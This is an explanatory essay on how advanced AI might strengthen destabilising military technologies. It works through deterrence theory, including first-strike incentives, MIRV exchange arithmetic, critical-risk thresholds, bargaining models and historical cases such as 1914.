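# Advanced AI and destabilising military technologies

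## What makes a military technology destabilising?

Strategists call a military technology destabilising when it gives rival states a pressing reason to attack first in a crisis or to keep building more weapons in quieter times. This depends little on how destructive the technology is. A submarine loaded with nuclear missiles can kill millions of people, but most strategists consider it stabilising because an enemy who cannot find it gains nothing from a surprise attack. A missile with the same warheads in a silo can be destabilising, because an enemy who knows its location may gain by destroying it first.

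Advanced AI has given new importance to the old distinction between stabilising and destabilising military technologies. Advanced AI here means AI that does much of the work of skilled people in research, engineering, hacking or military planning, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built. Such AI could improve many weapons at once, along with the sensors and defences that oppose them. Strategists worked out decades ago most of the concepts needed to judge whether this would make rivals safer or more inclined to shoot first.

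### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) traces much international conflict to the lack of any authority that states can call on for protection. A state that arms to protect itself usually also gains the means to attack others, which makes them less safe. This is the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade. Germany built its own fleet, which British ministers saw as preparation for an invasion. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but argues that the ministers overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

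How severe the security dilemma is depends on what happens to a state that wrongly trusts its rival. A state that would survive the mistake can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that a single attack would destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Its reaction then gives other states an ambiguous sign of a threat.

### Why an equilibrium can be dangerous

In a 1903 memorandum, a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Building alone would give Britain a defensive advantage or Russia an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis, who reprints the memorandum, points out that Nicholson never mentioned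 the possibility that neither country would build.

If Russian planners reasoned the same way, two railways facing each other across the frontier would be an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense, a set of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone. An equilibrium may still be bad for both sides. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit leaves the others with nothing. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone chasing rabbits are both equilibria, and suspicion alone can move a group from the first to the second. The prisoner's dilemma is worse because, if the two players meet only once, mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

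A military equilibrium is a set of forces and postures that neither side gains by abandoning alone. It is destabilising if each side does better by attacking first once it thinks war is likely. Imagine two states that both keep their nuclear bombers parked on open airfields. Neither would scrap its bombers while the other kept them, so the arrangement may last for decades and look like peace. In a crisis, however, each government knows that a dawn raid would catch the other's bombers on the ground, and that the other government knows this too. Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which first set out the theory at length, calls the result the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

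The fear arises only if leaders believe their forces are vulnerable. Jervis remarks that the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable forces, would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood how vulnerable those forces were.

### Strategic stability and the second strike

In the narrow sense that is useful here, strategic stability is the condition in which rivals have no pressing reason to attack first (crisis stability) or to keep building more weapons (arms-race stability). Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, would narrow it further, to cover only what states do out of fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first. Officials use the phrase more loosely, to mean the absence of any war between nuclear powers or general harmony.

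Acton also argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A government that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. The Cold War had examples of nearly all of these. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, though the Soviet Union never carried them out. In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet strike was imminent. In early 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which seems to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

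Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, stabilises the relationship between nuclear-armed rivals. If each of two rivals could destroy the other even after being struck first, they live under mutual assured destruction. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's weapons (especially nuclear ones) rather than its cities, threaten that condition.

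Missile defences can encourage or discourage a first strike, depending on what they protect. A state with interceptors around its cities might strike first and count on them to stop whatever missiles the victim has left. Interceptors around missile silos protect a state's ability to retaliate. For this reason, Jervis notes, some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities and favoured them around missile fields. Acton adds that the weapons used to attack nuclear forces need not be nuclear themselves. Some of America's potential adversaries worry that precise conventional missiles could destroy much of their nuclear force before launch and that interceptors could then stop the rest.

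Critics have long argued that this approach pays too much attention to weapons and too little to politics. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that countries do not go to war merely because they mistakenly expect an attack. Acton agrees but argues that this does not undermine the theory, which concerns what happens after relations have broken down for some other reason. He also concedes that the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles only partly determine whether a leader fires, because bad advice, panic and misread signals can push a leader to do so when the hardware gives no reason to. It therefore seems right to call a technology destabilising if it makes a crisis more likely to end in war, even if it does nothing to cause the crisis.

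### Cheap attacks and early attacks

People who say that a weapon "favours the offence" may mean either the offence-defence balance or first-strike advantage. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must invest to succeed, relative to what the defender has invested. First-strike advantage is how much better a side does by attacking first than it does if its rival attacks first. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann distinguish between the two. Jervis had earlier asked separately whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence, and whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

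The relative cost of attack and defence matters most in arms races, while timing matters most in a crisis. If defence is cheaper than attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the race gradually stops.

A technology can make conquest easier without increasing the advantage of striking first, or the reverse. Suppose a new armoured vehicle lets an army overrun a line of trenches with half the forces, and both sides keep these vehicles scattered and well hidden. Conquest is easier, but neither side has much reason to rush, because a first strike would destroy few of the other's vehicles. Now suppose instead that each side finds a way to disable the other's radars for a single day, and that it works only once. Taking territory over a long war would be about as hard as before, but a government that waits may be attacked while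 its radars are down and lose the chance to use its own method. Submarine-launched nuclear missiles are the clearest real example of the first kind of technology. Destroying cities with them costs far less than defending cities against them, but a country gains little by firing first if the enemy's submarines will survive to retaliate.

The two often go together, as Jervis observes. If offence is cheap, both sides tend to buy forces suited to attack, which are tempting to use early.

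### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combined the question of whether offence or defence has the advantage with the question of whether a state can tell a rival's offensive posture from a defensive one. With land-based missiles, it cannot, because the same missile can be used to retaliate for an attack on cities or to start a war by striking the other side's silos. The distinction is easier to make with submarine-launched missiles. They are poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so a state that wants to disarm its rival at sea has to buy separate, visible equipment for anti-submarine warfare. The two questions give four combinations, and Jervis illustrated each with a nuclear example.

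| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even contented states behave like aggressors. *Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other.* | The security dilemma persists, but both sides can be reasonably safe. *Both sides rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy.* |
| **Postures can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose purchases give warning. *Both sides rely on submarines that the other can hunt effectively.* | Doubly stable. *Both sides rely on submarines that nobody can find.* |

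Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right-hand box, since attacking is usually harder than defending but few armies are purely defensive. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left-hand box, but only because statesmen misjudged their own weapons. If they had understood how much trenches and machine guns favoured defence, Europe would have been in the safest box.

The scheme is a way of sorting cases, not a smooth scale of danger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later formal treatment, also finds that states do best when defence has a strong advantage. As offence gains, however, their welfare first falls and then rises, so they are worse off in the middle of the range than when offence is strongest. A shift towards offence can therefore do harm well before conquest becomes easy.

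### A worked example: many warheads on one missile

The clearest case of a technology that rewards the first attacker is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile release several warheads, each with its own target. The United States began to deploy MIRVs around 1970. According to the Arms Control Association, American and Soviet designers eventually put ten or more on a single missile.

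Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and one warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the one silo it is aimed at. A silo then survives one warhead with probability 0.2 and, if the outcomes are independent, survives two with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
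| Victim's missiles left | about 20 | about 4 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 80 |
| Victim's warheads left | about 20 | about 40 |
| Attacker's warheads left | 0 | 800 |

With single warheads, each missile fired destroys only 0.8 of a missile on average, so the attacker disarms itself faster than it disarms the victim. It ends the exchange with no missiles, facing an opponent that still has 20. With ten warheads per missile, each missile fired destroys 4.8 on average, and the attacker keeps four-fifths of its force to deter or answer retaliation. The governments are no more hostile in the second column than in the first and have no more missiles, but striking first is now far better than waiting for the other side to do it.

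Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* describes how a missile with many warheads gives both sides a reason to strike first. Its owner can use it more effectively in a disarming strike, and an opponent can destroy many warheads by hitting one missile. This puts pressure on the owner to "use them or lose them", which *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) sets out as the standard case against such missiles before disputing it. An owner can avoid losing the missiles by launching on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before it lands. The attacker's warheads would then hit empty silos, but a false alarm could start the war.

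The table may make the advantage of striking first look more absolute than it is. Forty surviving warheads could still wreck forty cities, so any sane government would much prefer peace to striking first, and would be tempted to strike only if it believed war was coming anyway. A victim with submarines at sea would also have far more than four missiles left. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997), used the same survival formula to model exchanges between equal forces, weighing the damage each side would suffer and inflict. With 1,000 missiles a side, forces with three warheads per missile were much less stable than forces with one. With only 100 a side, the difference nearly disappeared, because an attacker with so few warheads did better to aim more of them at targets other than silos. The instability returns with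 ten warheads per missile. Using the example's figures and 1,000 other targets, Canavan's equations give a cost of striking first that is less than a third of the cost of striking second.

Canavan also found that stability falls as the kill probability rises. AI could raise that probability without anyone adding warheads, by improving guidance or helping to locate mobile launchers.

A state could want these weapons without having aggressive aims. According to CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, American planners in the 1960s had more Soviet targets than missiles, and extra warheads were a cheap way to cover them. In 1967 Paul Nitze, then deputy secretary of defence, showed a congressional committee that ten small warheads would destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos as one very large warhead, and ten times as many airfields. The essay urges the United States to load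 more warheads again, now that the treaty limiting them has lapsed. By its count, the United States has 1,419 deployed warheads to cover about 1,020 Chinese and Russian intercontinental missiles, too few to aim two at each. It acknowledges the first-strike objection but replies that a growing imbalance in counterforce would weaken American promises to allies. That may be so, but the ability to destroy those missiles would frighten Beijing and Moscow, recreating the security dilemma of 1967.

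### What it means to "differentially favour" a technology

MIRVs had one main effect on the military balance. AI's effect is harder to assess because AI is, as *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes it, a general-purpose technology. It can help an engineer design a quieter submarine and help an analyst listen for it. Knowing that AI helps attackers is therefore not useful, since it helps nearly everyone. Assessing whether AI *differentially favours* destabilising technologies means working out which technologies gain most from it, and which gain soonest.

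The timing of AI's improvements matters as much as their size. Suppose AI eventually improves submarine detection and concealment equally, but improves detection five years earlier. Both navies would have reason to worry about their deterrents for those five years, even though the final balance would be unchanged. The same problem arises if one country gets better sensors well before its rival gets better submarines.

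Nobody has a general answer to what makes a military technology destabilising. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, writing for CNAS (2019), an American defence think-tank, said one of the most important open questions was whether tools such as drone swarms and automated searches for software flaws would help attackers or defenders more. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technologies, list both destabilising and stabilising effects. AI that sifts data from widespread sensors could expose mobile missiles and submarines, and hackers might cut leaders off from their nuclear forces. But AI could also help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis, and good cyber defence keeps their orders getting through. The roundtable's contributors are pessimistic about the short and medium term. Trinkunas and Lin accept that rivals may later use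 the same technologies to restore the balance, but do not yet see how.

The mechanisms to examine are cheap autonomous weapons, hacking, tracking hidden nuclear forces, cheaper missile defence, and precise conventional strikes on nuclear weapons or the leaders who control them. Two others, pressure to hand military choices to faster machines and sudden shifts of power, work through the fears of decision-makers. A sudden shift could provoke a preventive attack, which aims to forestall a future loss of power. Unlike a preemptive attack, it can happen even when no government expects an imminent attack.

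## How can technology make striking first rational?

A government that wants peace may still attack first if it thinks its rival is about to attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980), asks whether two rational opponents could end up at war this way. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

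### A game of waiting and striking

In a simplified version of Schelling's game, two states decide at the same moment whether to wait or strike. If both wait, neither loses anything. A state that strikes loses *a*, which includes the damage from any retaliation. A state that waits while the other strikes loses *b*. If there is a first-strike advantage, *b* is larger than *a*. The table gives the losses for one state, and the other faces the same losses.

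| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | *b* |
| **State strikes** | *a* | *a* |

It is an equilibrium for both states to wait, because a state that struck would lose *a* instead of nothing. It is also an equilibrium for both to strike, because a state that waited would lose *b* instead of *a*. Both states prefer the equilibrium in which they wait, as the hunters in Rousseau's story prefer the stag, but a state cannot rely on that outcome if it doubts that its rival will wait.

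Suppose a government expects to lose *a* if it strikes first and *b* if it waits and its rival strikes. If it puts the probability of a rival strike at *P*, its expected loss from waiting is *P* × *b*, so striking first gives a smaller expected loss once *P* exceeds *a*/*b*. If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the government would strike only if it put the chance of attack above 60%. A new sensor that lets each side find and destroy most of the missiles that would have retaliated might reduce *a* to 20. If *b* stays at 100, the threshold falls to 20%, and a government that puts the chance of attack at 25% would now strike instead of waiting.

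Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the research organisation RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, not the gap between them. If *a* were 560 and *b* 600, striking first would save the same 40 units as before, but the threshold would be 0.93. Weapons that make war ruinous for both sides can therefore make a crisis more stable, even if the side that moves first suffers somewhat less. Vulnerable missiles with many warheads can have the opposite effect, because they can make striking first far less costly than striking second.

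Ellsberg used the idea to criticise a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little deterrence because a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. They would hardly raise the Soviet Union's losses from striking first (*a*), but would greatly raise its losses from being struck first (*b*). If *a* rose from 60 to 62 and *b* from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.41. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, because the United States would now gain more by moving first. Submarines have the opposite effect because a surprise attack cannot destroy them. They raise *a* towards *b*, and if the two are equal, a government has no reason to strike even when it is certain that its rival will.

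The threshold also falls if a state expects greater losses without a nuclear war. Suppose it is losing a conventional war and expects to lose 30 units even if nobody uses nuclear weapons. Its threshold is (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 0.43, although the weapons have not changed. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war and uprisings at home among the shocks that could have this effect.

The game leaves out a great deal. One calculating actor makes a single decision, whereas real governments can also put forces on alert, make threats, negotiate or blunder. The game measures the loss of cities, armies and the regime itself on one scale. It also treats a state that strikes as suffering the same loss whether or not its rival was about to strike too. Finally, it does not explain where *P* comes from, the question that interested Schelling most.

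### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that small fears of attack do not multiply between rational players who know the basic risks, even though each might seem to have reason to strike before the other attacks out of fear. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, both accept the risk and wait. If one player's chance rises above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks deliberately. The danger of war therefore either stays at the basic risk of error or jumps to certainty, and one unreliable state is enough to cause the jump.

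A state can therefore gain by giving up its own ability to achieve surprise. Suppose one player has a 0.6 chance of attacking by mistake and the other a 0.2 chance. The more reliable player does better by attacking, its rival knows this, and both end up with a payoff of 0. If the reliable player could not achieve surprise, it would have no motive to attack, and its expected payoff would be 0.08. For the same reason, Schelling thought that a state might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

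Fears multiply when warning systems are imperfect. A government that fears attack can order its officers to act on weaker evidence. They will then miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms, so a mistaken attack on the rival becomes more likely. The rival sees the added danger and relaxes its own standard of evidence. Each response is sensible, but both sides end up in more danger than if they had agreed to demand better evidence. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither side can observe how much evidence the other's officers would require in an emergency.

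Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modelled a bargaining game in which a rival's aggression provokes aggression in return only if states lose little by fighting and gain a large advantage by moving first. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be tougher tends to back down, as in the game of chicken. A technology that reduces the losses from war and makes surprise more valuable may therefore lead states to escalate where they would have backed down.

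### Measuring the temptation

Towards the end of the Cold War, analysts at RAND applied the comparison between striking first and striking second to whole arsenals. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as having a motive to strike first. Analysts estimate how many weapons each side would have left after an attack and how much damage those could do, and from this they derive a cost of going first and a cost of going second. In its usual form the index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

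index = (*a*₁/*b*₁) × (*a*₂/*b*₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two states. An index of 1 means that neither state gains by striking first, and an index near 0 means that the temptation to do so is great. If striking first has a cost of 60 for each state and going second has a cost of 100, the index is 0.36. If the cost of striking first falls to 20 for both, the index falls to 0.04.

Because the index multiplies the two states' ratios, it can give the same value to situations that differ in an important way in Schelling's game. An index of 0.2 could describe two states with ratios of about 0.45 each, or one state with a ratio of 0.2 facing another with a ratio of 1. In the first case, each state has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. The second case seems safer, because one state gains nothing by striking first and its rival need worry only about an attack made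 through malice or error.

The RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that stability depended more on the types of weapon and how each side based them than on the number of weapons. It found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time, but warned that cutting their numbers could increase instability. A later RAND study, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), again judged stability robust, but found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it.

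An index of this kind describes only the forces, not how often crises occur or how leaders behave in them. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, instead treated stability as the likelihood that nobody strikes over a given period, and tried to model the people who decide. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, extended the measure from two states to every possible coalition of the major nuclear powers. The multipolar case matters more now that American planners count Chinese missiles along with Russian ones.

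### When no bargain will hold

Schelling's players have no dispute apart from the risk that one might shoot the other. Most real rivals are in dispute over something they could divide, such as a border or an island. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked when a first-strike advantage would make every peaceful division unsustainable.

Let the thing in dispute be worth 1, and let *x* be state A's share under a peaceful deal, so that state B gets 1 − *x*. A wins a war with probability *p*₁ if it strikes first and *p*₂ if B does. Fighting costs A an amount *c*ᴬ and B an amount *c*ᴮ, measured in the same units as the prize. A keeps the peace if its share is at least what it would expect from attacking, *p*₁ − *c*ᴬ. B expects (1 − *p*₂) − *c*ᴮ from attacking, so it keeps the peace if A's share is no more than *p*₂ + *c*ᴮ. Some value of *x* satisfies both only if

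*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ

In words, the increase in the chance of winning that comes from moving first must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.15, and state A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second. The advantage of striking first is 0.2, less than the combined costs of 0.3, so a deal is possible. Any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If technology changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the advantage of striking first rises to 0.6, twice the combined costs. Each state would then need at least 0.65 of the prize to refrain from attacking, but the two shares would add up to 1.3. An equal split would still be better for both than a war in which they attacked simultaneously, since that would leave each with 0.35 on average. But neither could trust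 the other to honour the split when a surprise attack is worth 0.65.

Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. The victim of the first betrayal may be dead and unable to punish it later, so repeated dealings do not help them cooperate as they often do for other rivals.

The condition applies only when moving first improves the chance of winning. Fearon shows that if a technology merely makes attacking cheaper than defending, the range of possible deals shrinks but some deal always remains. A technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may even discourage war between states that care mainly about survival. Two weapons that both "favour the offence" can therefore have opposite effects. Moving first can raise the chance of winning by at most 1, so no first-strike advantage can rule out a deal if the combined costs of war exceed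 the value of the prize.

Fearon doubted that the condition often fails outright. Rivals who have had a given technology for years without fighting evidently have some deal that holds. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer possible deals, and other problems, such as a prize that is hard to divide or a bluff about military strength, then prevent agreement. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantage as one of several cases in which a large, rapid shift in power causes a bargain to break down.

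Fearon was more dismissive of Schelling's version, in which neither side wants to attack unless the other will. He argued that the two governments could simply talk. That seems too quick, because in Schelling's payoffs a player who means to attack gets 0.5 if the other side waits and 0 if it attacks as well, so an attacker also has a reason to offer reassurance. Words alone would therefore reveal little about who was sincere. Submarines and other forces that are hard to destroy would make sincerity matter less.

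### When states choose how heavily to arm

So far, each side's forces have been fixed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two identical states that choose both how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Each state has resources worth 1 in every period and spends a share *g* on arms. The disputed issues are worth *γ* per period, and ruling the other's territory would be worth *μ*. War costs the winner *c* per period. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The offence-defence balance *m* is the ratio of the defender's arms to the attacker's at which each is equally likely to win, so if *m* is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance. If both have equal arms, the attacker wins with probability *m*/(*m*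 + 1).

Peace that lasts indefinitely is worth (1 − *g* + *γ*/2)/(1 − *δ*), since the states split the issues and go on paying for arms. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth

1 − *g* + [*m*/(*m* + 1)] × [*γ* − *c* + *δ*(1 + *μ*)]/(1 − *δ*)

The winner wins every disputed issue, keeps its own resources, gains the loser's territory and never has to buy arms again, while the loser gets nothing.

As an invented example, let *g* be 0.1, *γ* 0.4, *μ* 0.5, *c* 0.3 and *δ* 0.9. Peace is then worth 11. When offence and defence are even, attacking is worth 8.15, so neither state attacks. When *m* is 3, attacking is worth about 11.8, and war is the only equilibrium. Peace stops being an equilibrium when *m* rises above about 2.3. Between 1 and 2.3, the states are in Schelling's position, where peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. If defence has the advantage and attacking a peaceful state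 does not pay, peace is the only equilibrium. There is also a strange case, which the authors call "rope-a-dope" after Muhammad Ali's boxing tactic, in which each state wants a war but would rather the other attacked first.

When states choose their own arms, each buys just enough in peacetime to make attacking it unprofitable. As technology favours offence more, deterrence requires more arms. This spending leaves less for consumption and investment, so peace becomes less valuable and gambling on a war to end the rivalry becomes more attractive. Beyond some point, no affordable level of arms deters an attack.

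Among states at war, spending is highest when offence and defence are evenly matched, because extra forces then have the most effect on who wins. If the act of attacking gives one side an overwhelming advantage, a few more divisions hardly matter. The table applies the paper's formulas to four values of *m*.

| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Gain from a tenth more arms | Chance that an operation ends in stalemate | Expected operations in the war |
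|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.8 points | 75% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4 points | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.7 points | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.8 points | 9% | 1.1 |

The last two columns come from a final version of the model, in which a war is a series of operations that each cost *k*. An operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), and the war then continues. The expected cost is therefore *k*(*m* + 1)/*m*, which falls as offence gains. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake, since its argument in words follows the version given here.)

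Together, these effects explain why welfare first falls and then rises as offence gets stronger. While peace lasts, each gain for offence forces states to spend more on arms. Once war is the equilibrium and offence has the advantage, further gains make wars smaller and shorter. A sudden jump in offensive technology could even leave people better off than they would be under a heavily armed peace, if a quick conquest unites the rivals under one government. The paper's main examples are the unification of China under Qin Shi Huang, who completed his conquests in nine years, and the unification of Japan around 1600.

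The paper advises caution about this result. Leaders often overestimate the advantage of attacking, and many wars they expected to win quickly turned into years of attrition, including Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Voluntary federation brings the same benefits as conquest without the war, and conquest can entrench a bad regime. The model also holds *m* constant, but armies that survive the first attack learn to counter it, as the Soviet army did after 1941.

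### Nuclear-armed rivals

The more hopeful side of the U depends on the winner eliminating the loser at a tolerable cost. Nuclear weapons undermine that assumption. The paper calls the result the Pyrrhic Victory condition, which holds when war costs so much that a state would prefer peace even to an attack certain to succeed. In the example above, raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.8 meets the condition. Certain victory is then worth 10.4, less than the 11 from peace, so no increase in *m* can produce a war. The paper suggests that the condition may currently hold for much of the world, and that this would be good news if cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons strengthened the offence.

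This is good news only while retaliation remains assured. The model treats the cost of war and the advantage of offence as separate quantities, but a technology that could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before launch would change both, making an attack more likely to succeed and reducing what the attacker suffers afterwards. In the example, with *m* at 3, lowering *c* from 0.8 back to 0.3 makes war the only equilibrium again. The paper acknowledges this in part, noting that effective missile defences would weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give.

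The model also implies that states protected by the Pyrrhic Victory condition need no arms at all. Nuclear powers do arm themselves, and one good reason is that their spending keeps the condition true. If a state stopped hiding its submarines and protecting its launchers, a rival might be able to defeat it without unacceptable losses.

Victory ends the need for arms in a world of two states, but the paper counts nine countries with nuclear weapons, so a country that defeated one nuclear rival would face the rest with a depleted arsenal. The model also omits the damage a nuclear war would do to countries that took no part, and the chance of an accidental nuclear war. It therefore gives little reason to hope that nuclear rivals would be better off if offence became overwhelming. The other half of the curve, where better offence makes peace more expensive and less secure, applies to them more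 readily.

### Mistaken beliefs

These calculations apply even if the technology doesn't work, because the costs and probabilities are leaders' estimates, which Ellsberg explicitly treats as subjective. In the case where Fearon's condition holds, striking first gives a 0.6 chance of winning. If each government wrongly believes that its new weapons have raised its own chance to 0.8, each will insist on at least 0.65 of the prize. No division can then satisfy both, even though the weapons haven't changed either side's actual chance of winning.

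A false belief on one side can give both sides reason to strike first. Suppose two states each see a 0.3 chance of the other striking through malice or error, and each has a threshold of 0.6, so both wait. One then becomes mistakenly convinced that an AI system can locate nearly all of its rival's missiles. The loss it expects from striking first falls from 60 to 20, its threshold falls to 0.2, and it prepares to attack. Even if the rival knows the system is useless, it can see that an attack is coming, so it has reason to strike first.

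Bressler, Trager and Dafoe see the opening of the Western Front in 1914 as an example of this. They argue that France and Germany attacked at almost the same time because both wrongly thought that offence had the advantage. Fearon is more cautious about the same crisis. He points out that the advantage of striking first became a concern only in late July, and that it competed with political reasons to let the other side move first.

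Correcting such beliefs may be harder with AI than with missiles, which satellites can count. A state that revealed how its hacking tools or tracking software worked would help its rival defeat them. Fearon describes a similar difficulty in 1904, when Japan would have reduced its chance of winning a war against Russia by explaining to Russia how it planned to win. A state without such tools would find it at least as hard to prove that it had none.

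## Does history show that offensive technology causes war?

If the models are right, wars should be more common when attacking is easy, or when leaders think it is. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that the past two centuries support this. Conquest is almost never easier than defence, so Van Evera counts a period as favouring offence if conquest was easier than usual. Surprise attacks bring larger rewards in such periods. Suppose a state could turn a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage by striking first. That would be enough to win if conquest took one and a half times the defender's forces, but would do little good if it took three times. When conquest is easier, governments also have more reason to keep secrets, to present rivals with faits accomplis instead of negotiating, and to attack a rising rival before it becomes too strong.

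Van Evera tested the idea on Europe's great powers. For each period, he estimated whether military conditions favoured attackers or defenders, how diplomacy changed that balance, and what leaders believed about it. Diplomacy mattered because allies, or outside powers such as Britain, could come to a victim's aid.

| Period | Military conditions favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders thought it favoured | War among great powers |
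|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither clearly | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
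| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Leaders' beliefs about the balance fit the incidence of war best, but they differ from the actual balance only in 1890–1918, so this table's support for the claim that beliefs matter more than reality rests on the First World War. Van Evera also made the estimates himself, knowing when the wars had happened.

Another test is ancient China, where wars grew bloodier as mass infantry and siege engines made conquest easier. About two hundred states in the eighth century BCE had become one by the late third century. Van Evera considers this test weak because historians know too little about ancient Chinese society to rule out other causes.

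### 1914 and 1967

By 1914 all the European powers had adopted offensive military doctrines. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to send most of its army west to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had finished mobilising. Every day of Russian preparation cut into that time. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège in the first days, so mobilisation led almost directly to invasion. In France, General Joseph Joffre had argued in 1913 that the country needed a larger standing army because reservists would take three or four weeks to mobilise, by which time the war would be settled. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, Germany followed on 1 August, and German troops entered Belgium on 4 August. Van Evera regards the Russian and French mobilisations as preemptive.

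The generals had misjudged their weapons. Fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage. Defenders could bring up reinforcements on their own railways, while invaders had to advance beyond tracks that the retreating army had destroyed. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, most of them while attacking. But moving early still had some value. The German army overran most of Belgium and part of northern France before the Allies stopped it on the Marne in September, and defensive firepower then helped it hold most of that ground for four years.

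Historians disagree about how far belief in the offensive explains the First World War. The political scientist Keir Lieber, drawing on newer archival work, argued in 2007 that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate the continent. If he is right, the best-known case of a war blamed on false faith in the offensive was caused by German ambition instead.

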